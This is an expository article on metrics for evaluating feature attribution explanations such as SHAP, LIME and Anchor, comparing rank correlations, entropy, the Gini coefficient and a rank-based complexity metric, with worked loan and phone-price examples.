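# Rank-Based and Value-Based Metrics for Evaluating Feature Attribution Explanations

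## Attributions, rankings and rank correlation

A feature attribution method, or explainer, explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a number, called an attribution, for its part in the prediction. For example, if a bank's model estimates that an applicant will repay a loan, the explainer gives an attribution to income, loan amount and each of the other features. Explainers came into wide use because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to read directly.

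Different explainers often disagree about the same prediction, and outside artificial test cases nobody knows the correct attributions. Researchers have therefore proposed metrics that score an explanation without comparing it to a correct answer. Most of these are value-based, meaning their results can change when the attributions change even if the order of the features stays the same. Rank-based metrics use only the order. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) proposed rank-based versions of metrics for complexity, faithfulness and stability. They needed these metrics for a method that merges the outputs of several explainers into a single ranking of features, and they compared them with value-based metrics on credit data.

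A metric can use the order of the features instead of their attributions and still measure the same quality if the order contains enough of the explanation's information.

### A loan application and three explainers

Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying and gives one particular applicant 66%. An explainer might divide the difference among five features like this:

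| Feature | Attribution | Rank by signed score | Rank by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Late payments | −0.12 | 5 | 2 |
| Loan amount | −0.06 | 4 | 3 |
| Account age | +0.03 | 2 | 4 |
| Dependants | +0.01 | 3 | 5 |

The five attributions add up to 0.06, the difference between 60% and 66%. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an explainer whose attributions always add up in this way. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

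*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce SHAP's values, so the attributions need not add up to the prediction.

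Anchor produces a rule instead of scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, defined an anchor as a set of conditions that almost always keeps the prediction the same, whatever happens to the other features; in their experiments "almost always" meant at least 95% of the time. One rule they obtained for a lending model predicts a good loan when the applicant's credit score lies between 649 and 699 and the loan between $5,400 and $10,000. To set such rules beside SHAP and LIME, Chatterjee and colleagues turned them into scores with the formula

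$$C_i = 1 - \frac{n_i}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of samples in the dataset and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number whose value for feature *i* falls inside the rule's range. If 200 of 1,000 applicants had a credit score in that band, credit score would get 0.8. If 400 had asked for a loan in that range, loan amount would get 0.6. A feature that the rule leaves out has no range to fall outside of, so it gets 0. The formula therefore measures how narrow a condition is. Its results have no sign, and they are not amounts of probability as the SHAP values in the loan example are.

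### Complexity, faithfulness and stability

Complexity is how widely an explanation spreads importance over the features. An explanation that put nearly all the importance on income would be simpler than the one in the table. Faithfulness is how well the attributions reflect what the model does when features change or disappear. If the bank replaced the applicant's income with an average income and the prediction hardly changed, ranking income first would be unfaithful. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or the data changes slightly. Value-based versions often measure the opposite, sensitivity, so a low score is good.

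Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed mathematical definitions of explanation properties and found that papers used the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They define complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires of its user, but acknowledge that the formulas in use measure various notions of size. Two metrics with the same name can therefore disagree even when both use raw scores rather than ranks.

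### Order, spacing and size

A metric can use three levels of information in a set of attributions. The levels differ in how much the scores can change without changing the metric's result.

A metric that depends on order alone gives the same result after any increasing transformation of the scores. For instance, cubing the absolute scores in the table leaves income first and dependants last, but raises the ratio of income's score to that of late payments from 1.7 to 4.6.

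Other metrics, such as Pearson correlation (the ordinary correlation coefficient), depend on the relative spacing of scores, meaning the size of one gap compared with another. The gap between income and late payments (0.08) is 1.3 times the gap between late payments and loan amount (0.06). Multiplying every score by ten and adding three preserves that ratio, while cubing the scores raises it to about 4.1.

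Other metrics depend on exact size. The straight-line distance between two sets of attributions doubles when both sets double, even though the relative importance of the features hasn't changed. Some metrics fall between those that depend on spacing and those that depend on size. A metric that first divides each score by the total, as the entropy measure of complexity does, is unaffected by rescaling but changes when a constant is added to every score.

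Replacing scores with ranks keeps only their order. The scores for income and late payments differ by 0.08 and those for account age and dependants by 0.02, but each pair is one place apart in the ranking. An explanation with absolute scores of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 has the same ranking as the one in the table, yet it assigns almost all of the importance to one feature. Any rank-based metric that uses only the explanation's own ranking gives both explanations the same result. If such a metric agrees with a value-based one in practice, either spacing must happen to correlate with order in the explanations tested, or the value-based metric must make little use of spacing.

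A ranking also depends on whether it uses signed or absolute scores, which Chatterjee and colleagues call "impact" and "importance" respectively. In the table, late payments come second by absolute score and last by signed score. Subhash and colleagues define a ranking as running from the largest weight to the smallest, which on signed attributions would put the strongest evidence against the applicant at the bottom. Most work on comparing explainers ranks by absolute score, which hides disagreements about direction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows a pair of explanations with identical magnitudes for which the correlation of the ranks is 1.00 and the Pearson correlation of the signed scores is −0.83.

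The choice between signed and absolute scores also affects which transformations preserve the ranking. Adding 0.10 to every signed attribution in the loan example preserves the signed order, but it changes the attribution for late payments from −0.12 to −0.02, which drops that feature from second place to last by absolute score.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose that LIME explains the same loan prediction and finds late payments more important than income:

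| Feature | SHAP, absolute | Rank | LIME, absolute | Rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Late payments | 0.12 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan amount | 0.06 | 3 | 0.05 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Account age | 0.03 | 4 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dependants | 0.01 | 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Pearson correlation compares how far each score lies from the average of its own explanation:

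$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the two scores of feature *i*, and the bars mark averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.76 for the two explanations above.

Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks. When no features tie, it reduces to a shortcut:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

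where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two ranks of feature *i* and *n* is the number of features. The squared differences in the table add up to 4, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau goes through the features in pairs. A pair is concordant if both explanations put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

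$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five features make ten pairs. SHAP and LIME disagree on two of them (income against late payments, and loan amount against account age), so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's coefficient for the same two rankings is 0.8, and the two values differ only because the coefficients use different scales.

If LIME's score for income rose from 0.30 to 0.44, still just below its score for late payments, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau would not change. Pearson correlation would rise from 0.76 to 0.89, because the two explainers would then give income similarly high scores.

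#### Ties

Suppose SHAP had given loan amount and account age the same score, 0.05. The usual convention, which Schwarzschild and colleagues follow, gives tied features the average of the places they occupy, so the ranks become 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 5. Dense ranking gives tied features the same rank and continues with the next whole number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The shortcut formula is not exact when there are ties, so one has to apply the Pearson formula to the ranks. Spearman's correlation with LIME's ranking is then 0.87 for average ranks and 0.83 for dense ranks.

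Kendall's tau has a correction of its own, tau-b, which *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* uses. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) gives it as

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+t)(C+D+u)}}$$

where *t* and *u* count the pairs that tie in only one of the two rankings. For the example it is 0.74, against 0.70 without the correction.

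These differences are small because only two features tie, but Anchor produces many more ties. If a rule names two of twenty features, the other eighteen all score 0. Their average rank is 11.5 and their dense rank is 3, so any metric that does arithmetic with rank numbers will give very different results with the two methods. Chatterjee and colleagues include Anchor among the three explainers they test but state no rule for ties.

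#### Is order the right thing to compare?

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation is a poor way to compare explanations. Their illustration is a seven-word film review ending in "great". One explainer gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" 1.00; another gives the first six words the same scores in reverse and gives "great" 0.80. A reader would say that the explanations agree. Pearson correlation is 0.99, but Kendall's tau is −0.43, because fifteen of the twenty-one pairs involve only the unimportant words and all fifteen are reversed. (Spearman's correlation is −0.25.)

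They then compared explainers on four text datasets and two kinds of model, and Pearson correlation was higher than Kendall's tau wherever the explanations were not identical. They take this as a sign that small differences between words of similar importance lower tau. This evidence is weaker than their illustration, because Kendall's tau is usually smaller than Pearson correlation for the same strength of association. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a tau of about 0.30. Jukić and colleagues report nearly the same values, 0.45 and 0.31, for the explainers DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP on a dataset of film snippets. On IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, the same two explainers have a Pearson correlation of 0.59 and a tau of 0.29, where normally distributed scores would give a tau of about 0.40. This larger gap fits their argument better,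 since a long review has more unimportant words whose order can change.

Pearson correlation means little when an explanation is nearly flat, with scores that barely vary. According to *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), the denominator of the formula then approaches zero, and a tiny disturbance can change the result a great deal. Rank correlation means little in this case too, because the same disturbance can reorder features whose scores are almost equal.

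A compromise is possible when there are many rankings to average. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks the regions of each image by attribution, combines the ranks over a dataset, and applies Pearson correlation to the combined ranks. The paper argues that ranking again would discard the spacing between the combined ranks and could penalise small changes between nearly tied regions too heavily.

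### Three uses of rank correlation

Papers on explanation quality use Spearman's correlation for three different jobs, sometimes within a few pages of each other.

#### Comparing two explanations

In the loan example, Spearman's correlation compares SHAP's ranking of the features with LIME's for one applicant. It measures how closely the two explainers agree, not whether either is right.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) included this among six measures of agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They based the measures on interviews with 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement. Twenty-one named different sets of top features, 19 a different direction of contribution, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order among particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score. The table shows all six measures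 for the loan example, using the top three features by absolute score and assuming that LIME's signs match SHAP's.

| Measure | Definition | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that the two explanations have in common | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top *k* in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top *k* in common and with the same sign | 2/3 |
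| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top *k* in common, in the same position and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 0.8 |

Agreement between the same two explanations ranges from 0 to 0.8, depending on the measure. Here, swapping the top two features reduces rank agreement to zero but lowers the rank correlation only slightly. None of the six measures depends on the size or spacing of the attribution scores, though two use their signs.

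Krishna and colleagues used these measures to compare six explainers on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit dataset, which has twenty features. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were patches of similar pixels, while two explainers based on the model's gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels. These two results involve different explainers as well as different features, so the gap cannot be attributed to feature size alone.

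#### Serving inside a quality metric

A rank correlation can also be used as a metric to score a single explainer. It still compares two rankings of features, but both come from that explainer, one before some change and one after. The rank-based stability metric of Chatterjee and colleagues is the Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same applicant, one of them made after adding noise to the data behind the explainer. A high value indicates that the explainer is stable.

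In other metrics, a high value is bad. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), a paper on explaining text classifiers, uses Kendall's tau to compare an explainer's ranking of words for one possible class with its ranking for another. An explainer that ranks the words in the same order for every class gives the user little information about the decision. Several explainers, including one that directly uses the model's raw attention weights, scored close to 1.0, while the better ones scored below 0.05.

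#### Comparing two metrics

To find out whether a rank-based metric agrees with a value-based one, researchers compute both for many explanations and correlate the two lists of scores. The items being ranked are now whole explanations rather than features. For example, three explainers applied to 100 applicants produce 300 explanations, each with a rank-based and a value-based complexity score. A high Spearman's correlation means that the two metrics order the explanations similarly from simple to complex. It does not measure whether any two explanations rank the features alike. Spearman's correlation also ignores the spacing between scores, so two metrics can have a correlation of 1.0 and still differ on how much simpler one explanation is than another.

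*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses such correlations to distinguish metrics that measure different things from metrics that duplicate each other. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) uses both Spearman and Kendall correlations to compare evaluation methods with known answers. How high a correlation has to be is a matter of judgement. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* compares 14 metrics and treats two as potentially redundant only if their Kendall's tau exceeds 0.9. If there are no ties, two such metrics put more than 95% of pairs in the same order. With a tau of 0.6, which many readers would call a strong correlation, one pair in five is reversed.

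Chatterjee and colleagues use Spearman's correlation in two ways when they evaluate stability. Each score from their stability metric is a Spearman's correlation, and they also report the Spearman's correlation between these scores and those from a value-based sensitivity metric.

### Why use ranks at all?

The usual reason is that explainers work on different scales. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that values from different explainers are not directly comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports shares of a prediction. Value-based metrics can have the same problem. Subhash and colleagues note that common sensitivity metrics are hard to compare across explainers because each explainer may have its own range. For example, an explainer whose attributions are all twice as large looks twice as sensitive.

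Ranks remove that problem, but so does dividing each explanation's scores by their total or using Pearson correlation, and both of these alternatives keep the relative spacing of the scores. The case for ranks is stronger when the scores measure different quantities, because no rescaling can make a gap in one mean the same thing as a gap in the other. A gap of 0.1 between two SHAP values in the loan example is ten percentage points of repayment probability, while a gap of 0.1 between two of Anchor's scores is a tenth of the dataset.

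Some explanations rank features without scoring them. The method of Chatterjee and colleagues merges the rankings from LIME, SHAP and Anchor into a list of features in order of importance. Evaluating that list on the same metrics as the three original explainers requires metrics that need only ranks.

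## Complexity: entropy and its rank-based replacement

Complexity is the easiest of the three qualities to compute because a complexity metric needs only the finished explanation, without rerunning the model or comparing two explanations. The only input to its rank-based version is therefore a single list of ranks.

### Entropy of the attribution shares

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, argued that people cannot process much information at once, so an explanation that uses every feature may be too difficult to understand even if it is faithful. They measured complexity in two steps. The first divides each absolute attribution by the total, which gives each feature a share of the importance:

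$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

The second takes the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

where *d* is the number of features. In the loan example the absolute attributions add up to 0.42, so income has a share of 0.48, late payments 0.29, loan amount 0.14, account age 0.07 and dependants 0.02. The entropy is 1.27. It would be 0 if income had all the importance and ln 5, or 1.61, if all five features had equal shares.

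Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally important features. An entropy of 1.27 corresponds to about 3.5 such features, which is reasonable for an explanation with two large attributions, one medium one and two small ones.

Entropy can rise when explanations are combined. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one explainer gives two features attributions of −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each explanation has an entropy of 0. Their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two features.

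The maximum entropy, ln *d*, also depends on the number of features *d*, which matters when comparing datasets. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) computed entropy for three explainers on 32 datasets and found a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features. The datasets had 4 to 1,776 features, so the maximum ranged from 1.4 to 7.5. Dividing entropy by ln *d* would put every dataset on a scale from 0 to 1.

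Entropy also differs greatly between explainers on the same data. Pereira and colleagues report a mean entropy of 5.22 for a version of SHAP and 2.57 for feature ablation, using the most accurate models on inputs that every model got wrong. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction. These entropies correspond to about 185 equally important features for SHAP and 13 for feature ablation.

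Entropy is only a proxy for the effort needed to understand an explanation. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, warn that a metric may not measure what its authors claim, and cite the use of entropy to measure complexity as an example. For instance, entropy does not account for whether the features themselves are easy to understand.

### The Gini coefficient

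Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works equally well for inequality of importance. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (2i-d-1)\,a_{(i)}}{d\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_{(i)}}$$

where *a*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th smallest. The coefficient is 0 when all features are equally important and 1 − 1/*d* when one feature has all the importance. A high Gini coefficient therefore means a simple explanation, while a high entropy means a complex one. For the loan example it is 0.45.

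Entropy and the Gini coefficient usually agree, but not always. Suppose one explanation gives a feature 65% of the importance and four others 8.75% each, while another divides the importance equally among three features and gives the other two none. The second explanation is slightly simpler by entropy (1.10 against 1.13), but the first is simpler by the Gini coefficient (0.45 against 0.40). No rank-based metric could match both, so a correlation somewhat below 1 with either would not be a serious fault.

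### Normalized Rank-based Complexity

Chatterjee and colleagues proposed Normalized Rank-based Complexity, or NRC, for explanations that consist of a ranking:

$$\text{NRC} = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{R_i}\right)\cdot \log(d+1)\cdot\bigl(1+\alpha\cdot \text{std}(R)\bigr)$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the rank of feature *i*, std(*R*) is the standard deviation of the ranks, and α is a constant they set to 0.5. A lower NRC means a simpler explanation. The *Reference index* in the documentation for their software library, xai-agg, treats lower values as better by default.

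For the loan example, the reciprocals of the ranks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which add up to 2.28. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79. The ranks 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the last factor is 1.71. The product is 6.98.

None of these three factors depends on which feature has which rank. If there are no ties, the ranks of five features are always 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, so the sum of reciprocals and the standard deviation are always the same. **Without ties, every explanation of the same number of features has the same NRC.** Chatterjee and colleagues do not mention this consequence, but it follows directly from their formula:

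| Shares of importance | Entropy | Gini | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 6.98 |
| 0.48, 0.29, 0.14, 0.07, 0.02 (loan example) | 1.27 | 0.45 | 6.98 |
| 0.204, 0.202, 0.200, 0.198, 0.196 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 6.98 |

The first explanation is close to the simplest possible, and the last is close to the most complex. Ranking loses more information here than in most metrics because NRC does not depend on which features come first, so reversing the whole ranking would leave it unchanged.

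Despite its name, NRC is not normalized for the number of features. The logarithmic factor multiplies the result, and the other two factors also grow with *d*. Without ties, NRC is 6.98 for 5 features, 42.5 for 20 and 69.8 for 29. The maximum entropy only doubles between 5 and 29 features, from 1.61 to 3.37. Within one dataset, the logarithmic factor is constant, so it does not affect which explanation is scored as simpler.

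#### A price model with three explanations

*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) provides a real case in which explanations differ in spread but not in order. The paper fits a linear model to the prices of 807 mobile phones and divides the credit for its predictions among seven features in three ways. The nucleolus, from cooperative game theory, minimizes the largest shortfall between a group of features' value on its own and the credit it receives. The other two methods average absolute attributions over many phones, one using SHAP and the other LIME. All three explanations describe the model as a whole instead of a single prediction, but the complexity formulas still apply.

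| Feature | Nucleolus | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.466 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Storage | 0.300 | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| Battery | 0.163 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Main camera | 0.067 | 0.126 | 0.148 |
| Front camera | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Screen size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory (RAM) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gini** | 0.616 | 0.556 | 0.531 |
| **Entropy** | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| **NRC** | 10.36 | 10.36 | 10.36 |

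Entropy and the Gini coefficient both rate the nucleolus as the simplest explanation and LIME's as the most complex, while NRC is the same for all three. The three explanations also have the same deletion score, 0.980, because that score depends on the order in which features are removed. Delbianco and Tohmé report the Gini coefficients; the entropy and NRC can be calculated from the shares, using dense ranks for the two zeros.

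The differences in spread here are modest. A cruder value-based measure, the number of features needed to reach 80% of the importance, is 3 for all three explanations. The differences are larger for a second model in the same paper, which forecasts the size of retail orders from 15 features. The nucleolus reaches 80% of the importance with 6 features and has a Gini coefficient of 0.587, compared with 10 features and 0.257 for a version of SHAP. The two explanations rank the features differently, but if neither contains an exact tie, both have an NRC of 29.1.

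### How ties change the result

Since NRC is constant without ties, all of its variation within a dataset comes from ties. The rule for numbering tied features then matters a great deal. Suppose one of five features has all the importance and the other four tie at zero. With dense ranks the features are numbered 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which gives an NRC of 6.45. With average ranks they are numbered 1, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5, which gives 5.76. If all five features are equally important, their dense rank is 1 and their average rank is 3:

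| Explanation of five features | NRC, dense ranks | NRC, average ranks |
|---|---|---|
| One feature has all the importance | 6.45 | 5.76 |
| No ties | 6.98 | 6.98 |
| All five equally important | 8.96 | 2.99 |

Dense ranks put these explanations in a sensible order. Average ranks make the most spread-out explanation look the simplest, by a wide margin.

Dense ranks also have a problem when there are more features. A worked example in xai-agg, the authors' software library, uses the German credit data and turns each category of a variable such as housing into a separate feature, for a total of 29. Anchor's rules give most of these features a score of 0. The next table shows how the NRC of an explanation depends on the number of features with scores above zero, when those scores all differ and the remaining features tie at zero.

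| Features above zero | NRC, dense ranks | NRC, average ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 60.4 | 68.9 |
| 29 (no ties) | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| All 29 equally important | 98.6 | 6.6 |

With dense ranks, NRC falls as the number of features in the explanation increases to five, and then rises. A rule with one condition, the simplest possible explanation, has a higher NRC than a rule with seventeen (54.5). Average ranks order rules of different lengths correctly and fail only when all or nearly all features tie for first place.

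The dip occurs because the first and last factors of NRC change in opposite directions. When a rule has one condition, the other 28 features have dense rank 2 and each contribute 1/2 to the sum of reciprocals, or 14 in total. When a rule has five conditions, the other 24 features have rank 6 and contribute only 4 in total. The standard deviation of the ranks grows as the number of conditions increases, but at first too slowly to make up for the fall in the sum.

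The balance between the two factors depends on α. Chatterjee and colleagues chose 0.5 after preliminary experiments and describe the resulting penalty for dispersed ranks as nominal, but it is not small for long rankings. Without ties, it multiplies NRC by 1.7 for 5 features and by 5.2 for 29. If α were 0, the dense-rank version would be 51.0 for a one-condition rule, 21.4 for a five-condition rule and 13.5 for an explanation without ties, so explanations that used more features would look simpler.

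### The tie rule in the authors' software

SHAP and LIME rarely give two features exactly the same score unless both scores are 0. If only exact ties counted, nearly all of their explanations would have an NRC close to the maximum for rankings without a tie for first place. NRC would then do little more than separate Anchor from the other two. The output of xai-agg shows that the library also treats close scores as tied.

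The worked example includes a merged explanation for one applicant, in which 29 features have scores from 0.81 down to 0.0005 but only nine different ranks. Credit amount (0.0414) and a moderate checking account (0.0400) share sixth place. Ten features with scores from 0.0152 to 0.0059 share eighth place.

Neither the paper nor the documentation states the rule behind these ranks, but they are consistent with a procedure that goes down the list and groups features whose scores lie within some tolerance of the group's highest score. For the merged explanation, the tolerance has to be between 0.0093 and 0.0106, so a fixed tolerance of 0.01 is a natural guess.

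That guess fails for the SHAP explanation in the same example. Its scores run from 0.052 down to 0, and a tolerance of 0.01 would reduce them to four ranks with an NRC of 52.3, but the documentation gives 43.53. Matching that figure requires a tolerance between 0.00076 and 0.0009, which produces thirteen ranks. A tolerance of 5% of the standard deviation of each explanation's scores fits both cases. It equals 0.0099 for the merged explanation and 0.00076 for SHAP. The agreement with the printed NRC also confirms that the library uses dense ranks and the natural logarithm.

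This rule remains an inference from two explanations. The NRC values for LIME and Anchor cannot be used to check it, because both explainers sample at random and the library runs them again to compute the metric. One NRC value on the page, 18.4 for Anchor, is lower than any set of dense ranks for 29 features can produce, so that run must have used a different tie rule, formula or set of features.

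If the inferred rule is right, the library's version of NRC is no longer strictly rank-based. Rescaling the scores has no effect because the tolerance rescales with them, but changing the scores' relative spacing can create or remove ties even if their order stays the same.

This dependence on spacing makes NRC more useful. When a few features have most of the importance, the many small scores below them are close together relative to the standard deviation, so they tie and lower the NRC. In the phone example, the nucleolus gives the front camera 0.004, which would tie with the two zeros and reduce the nucleolus's NRC to 9.76, while SHAP and LIME would stay at 10.36. For the retail forecasts, the nucleolus would have an NRC of about 26 and SHAP about 30. In both cases, the simplest explanation by NRC is also the simplest by entropy. Such ties could explain much of the Spearman correlation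 of 0.56 to 0.78 that Chatterjee and colleagues measured between NRC and a value-based complexity metric.

#### Merged explanations and their scores

The same rule can give one ranking different NRC values, which is a problem for the merged explanations that NRC was designed to evaluate. A merged explanation is a ranking, so any scores attached to it come from the merging method, not the model. Suppose a method ranks 29 features without ties. If it gives them evenly spaced scores (29, 28, 27 and so on), no two scores fall within the tolerance and the NRC is 69.8. If it instead scores each feature by the inverse square of its rank (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), many of the lower scores fall within the tolerance, so only eight ranks remain and the NRC is 36.5.

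Chatterjee and colleagues use inverse squares of ranks when merging explanations by weighted sum. They also tried a weighted Condorcet method, which orders features by pairwise votes among the explainers. They compared the merged explanation with SHAP, LIME and Anchor on five datasets and ranked the four by NRC for each input, with the simplest in first place. The merged explanation's average place was between 1.0 and 1.8 with the weighted sum, but with the Condorcet method it was 4.0, the worst possible, on four datasets and 3.8 on the fifth.

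They concluded that the weighted sum was the better method, partly because of these results. But a Condorcet method that returned a strict order with evenly spaced scores would come last on NRC however well it chose the order. The paper does not describe the scores its Condorcet method returns, so this is only a possible explanation. A fair comparison of complexity would require giving both rankings the same scores, and their NRC would then be identical unless one of them contained real ties.

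### The case for NRC

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that, compared with value-based complexity metrics, NRC better captures how clear an explanation is when some features have nearly identical scores and is more resistant to small variations in the explanation.

Order alone cannot support the claim about nearly identical scores, since a ranking without ties does not show how close two scores are. The library's tolerance helps in some cases. If the shares are 0.900, 0.030, 0.027, 0.023 and 0.020, the tolerance makes the last four features tie, and the NRC is 6.45, the same as if their shares were equal. Entropy also works well here, at 0.463 for these shares and 0.464 if the last four features have 0.025 each.

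The tolerance does not help when all the features have similar scores, because it shrinks as the scores get closer together. For the shares 0.204, 0.202, 0.200, 0.198 and 0.196, the tolerance is 0.00016 and every gap is 0.002, so no features tie and the NRC is 6.98, the same as for the loan example. Evenly spaced scores can tie only if there are at least 69 features. A nearly flat explanation is the clearest case of nearly identical scores, and its entropy is correctly close to the maximum.

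The claim about small variations is true for explanations without ties, since their NRC never changes, even under large variations. An explanation could go from one dominant feature to five nearly equal ones and keep the same NRC, as long as no ties appeared. A complexity metric should resist noise but still respond to a change of that size.

NRC jumps when ties appear or disappear. Five features with shares of exactly 0.2 have an NRC of 8.96. Changing the shares to 0.204, 0.202, 0.200, 0.198 and 0.196 reduces NRC by 22%, to 6.98, but reduces entropy by only 0.0001. The library's tolerance does not prevent this jump, because equal scores have a standard deviation of 0 and therefore a tolerance of 0.

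The jumps can be much smaller when there are many features. In the library's SHAP example, the two features with a score of 0 are barely within the tolerance of the group above them. If they had a rank of their own, the NRC would rise from 43.5 to 44.0, or about 1%.

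## Faithfulness: attribution values and removal order

Computing a faithfulness metric means rerunning the model with some features changed or removed. Unlike complexity metrics, faithfulness metrics can therefore compare a ranking with the model's outputs. This lets a rank-based faithfulness metric distinguish good rankings from bad ones even when no features tie.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) sorted ten faithfulness metrics into two families. Four compare attribution values with changes in the model's output, and the other six use the attributions only to decide the order in which to remove or add features.

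### Metrics that use attribution values

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed, tests whether groups of features with larger total attributions have larger effects on the output. It draws many random groups of features, all of the same size. For each group *S* it replaces the features with baseline values, such as zero or the average, and records how far the output drops. The metric is the Pearson correlation between these drops and the groups' total attributions:

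$$\text{FC} = \text{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

where *f* is the model and *x*<sub>∖*S*</sub> is the input with the features in *S* replaced.

Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), treats the attributions as a forecast of the change in output and measures the forecast's squared error:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i I_i a_i - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

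Here *I* is a random perturbation, and *I<sub>i</sub>* is the amount it subtracts from feature *i*. If each feature is coded as 1 when present and 0 when removed, the forecast is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Lower infidelity is better.

The loan example shows how the two metrics differ. Its SHAP values are +0.20, −0.12, −0.06, +0.03 and +0.01. Suppose the model is additive, so removing any group of features changes the prediction by exactly the sum of their SHAP values. The next table compares the exact attributions with three distorted versions, with features removed one at a time.

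| Explanation | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attributions | 1.00 | 0 |
| All attributions doubled | 1.00 | 0.0118 |
| 0.10 added to each attribution | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Each attribution cubed | 0.94 | 0.0111 |

Infidelity penalizes all three distortions. Its value of 0.0118 for the doubled attributions corresponds to a typical error of 11 percentage points of repayment probability. Faithfulness correlation penalizes only cubing, because the other two distortions preserve relative spacing. Infidelity is therefore suitable when the user reads the attributions as amounts, but it unfairly penalizes explainers such as Anchor, whose scores are not amounts of probability.

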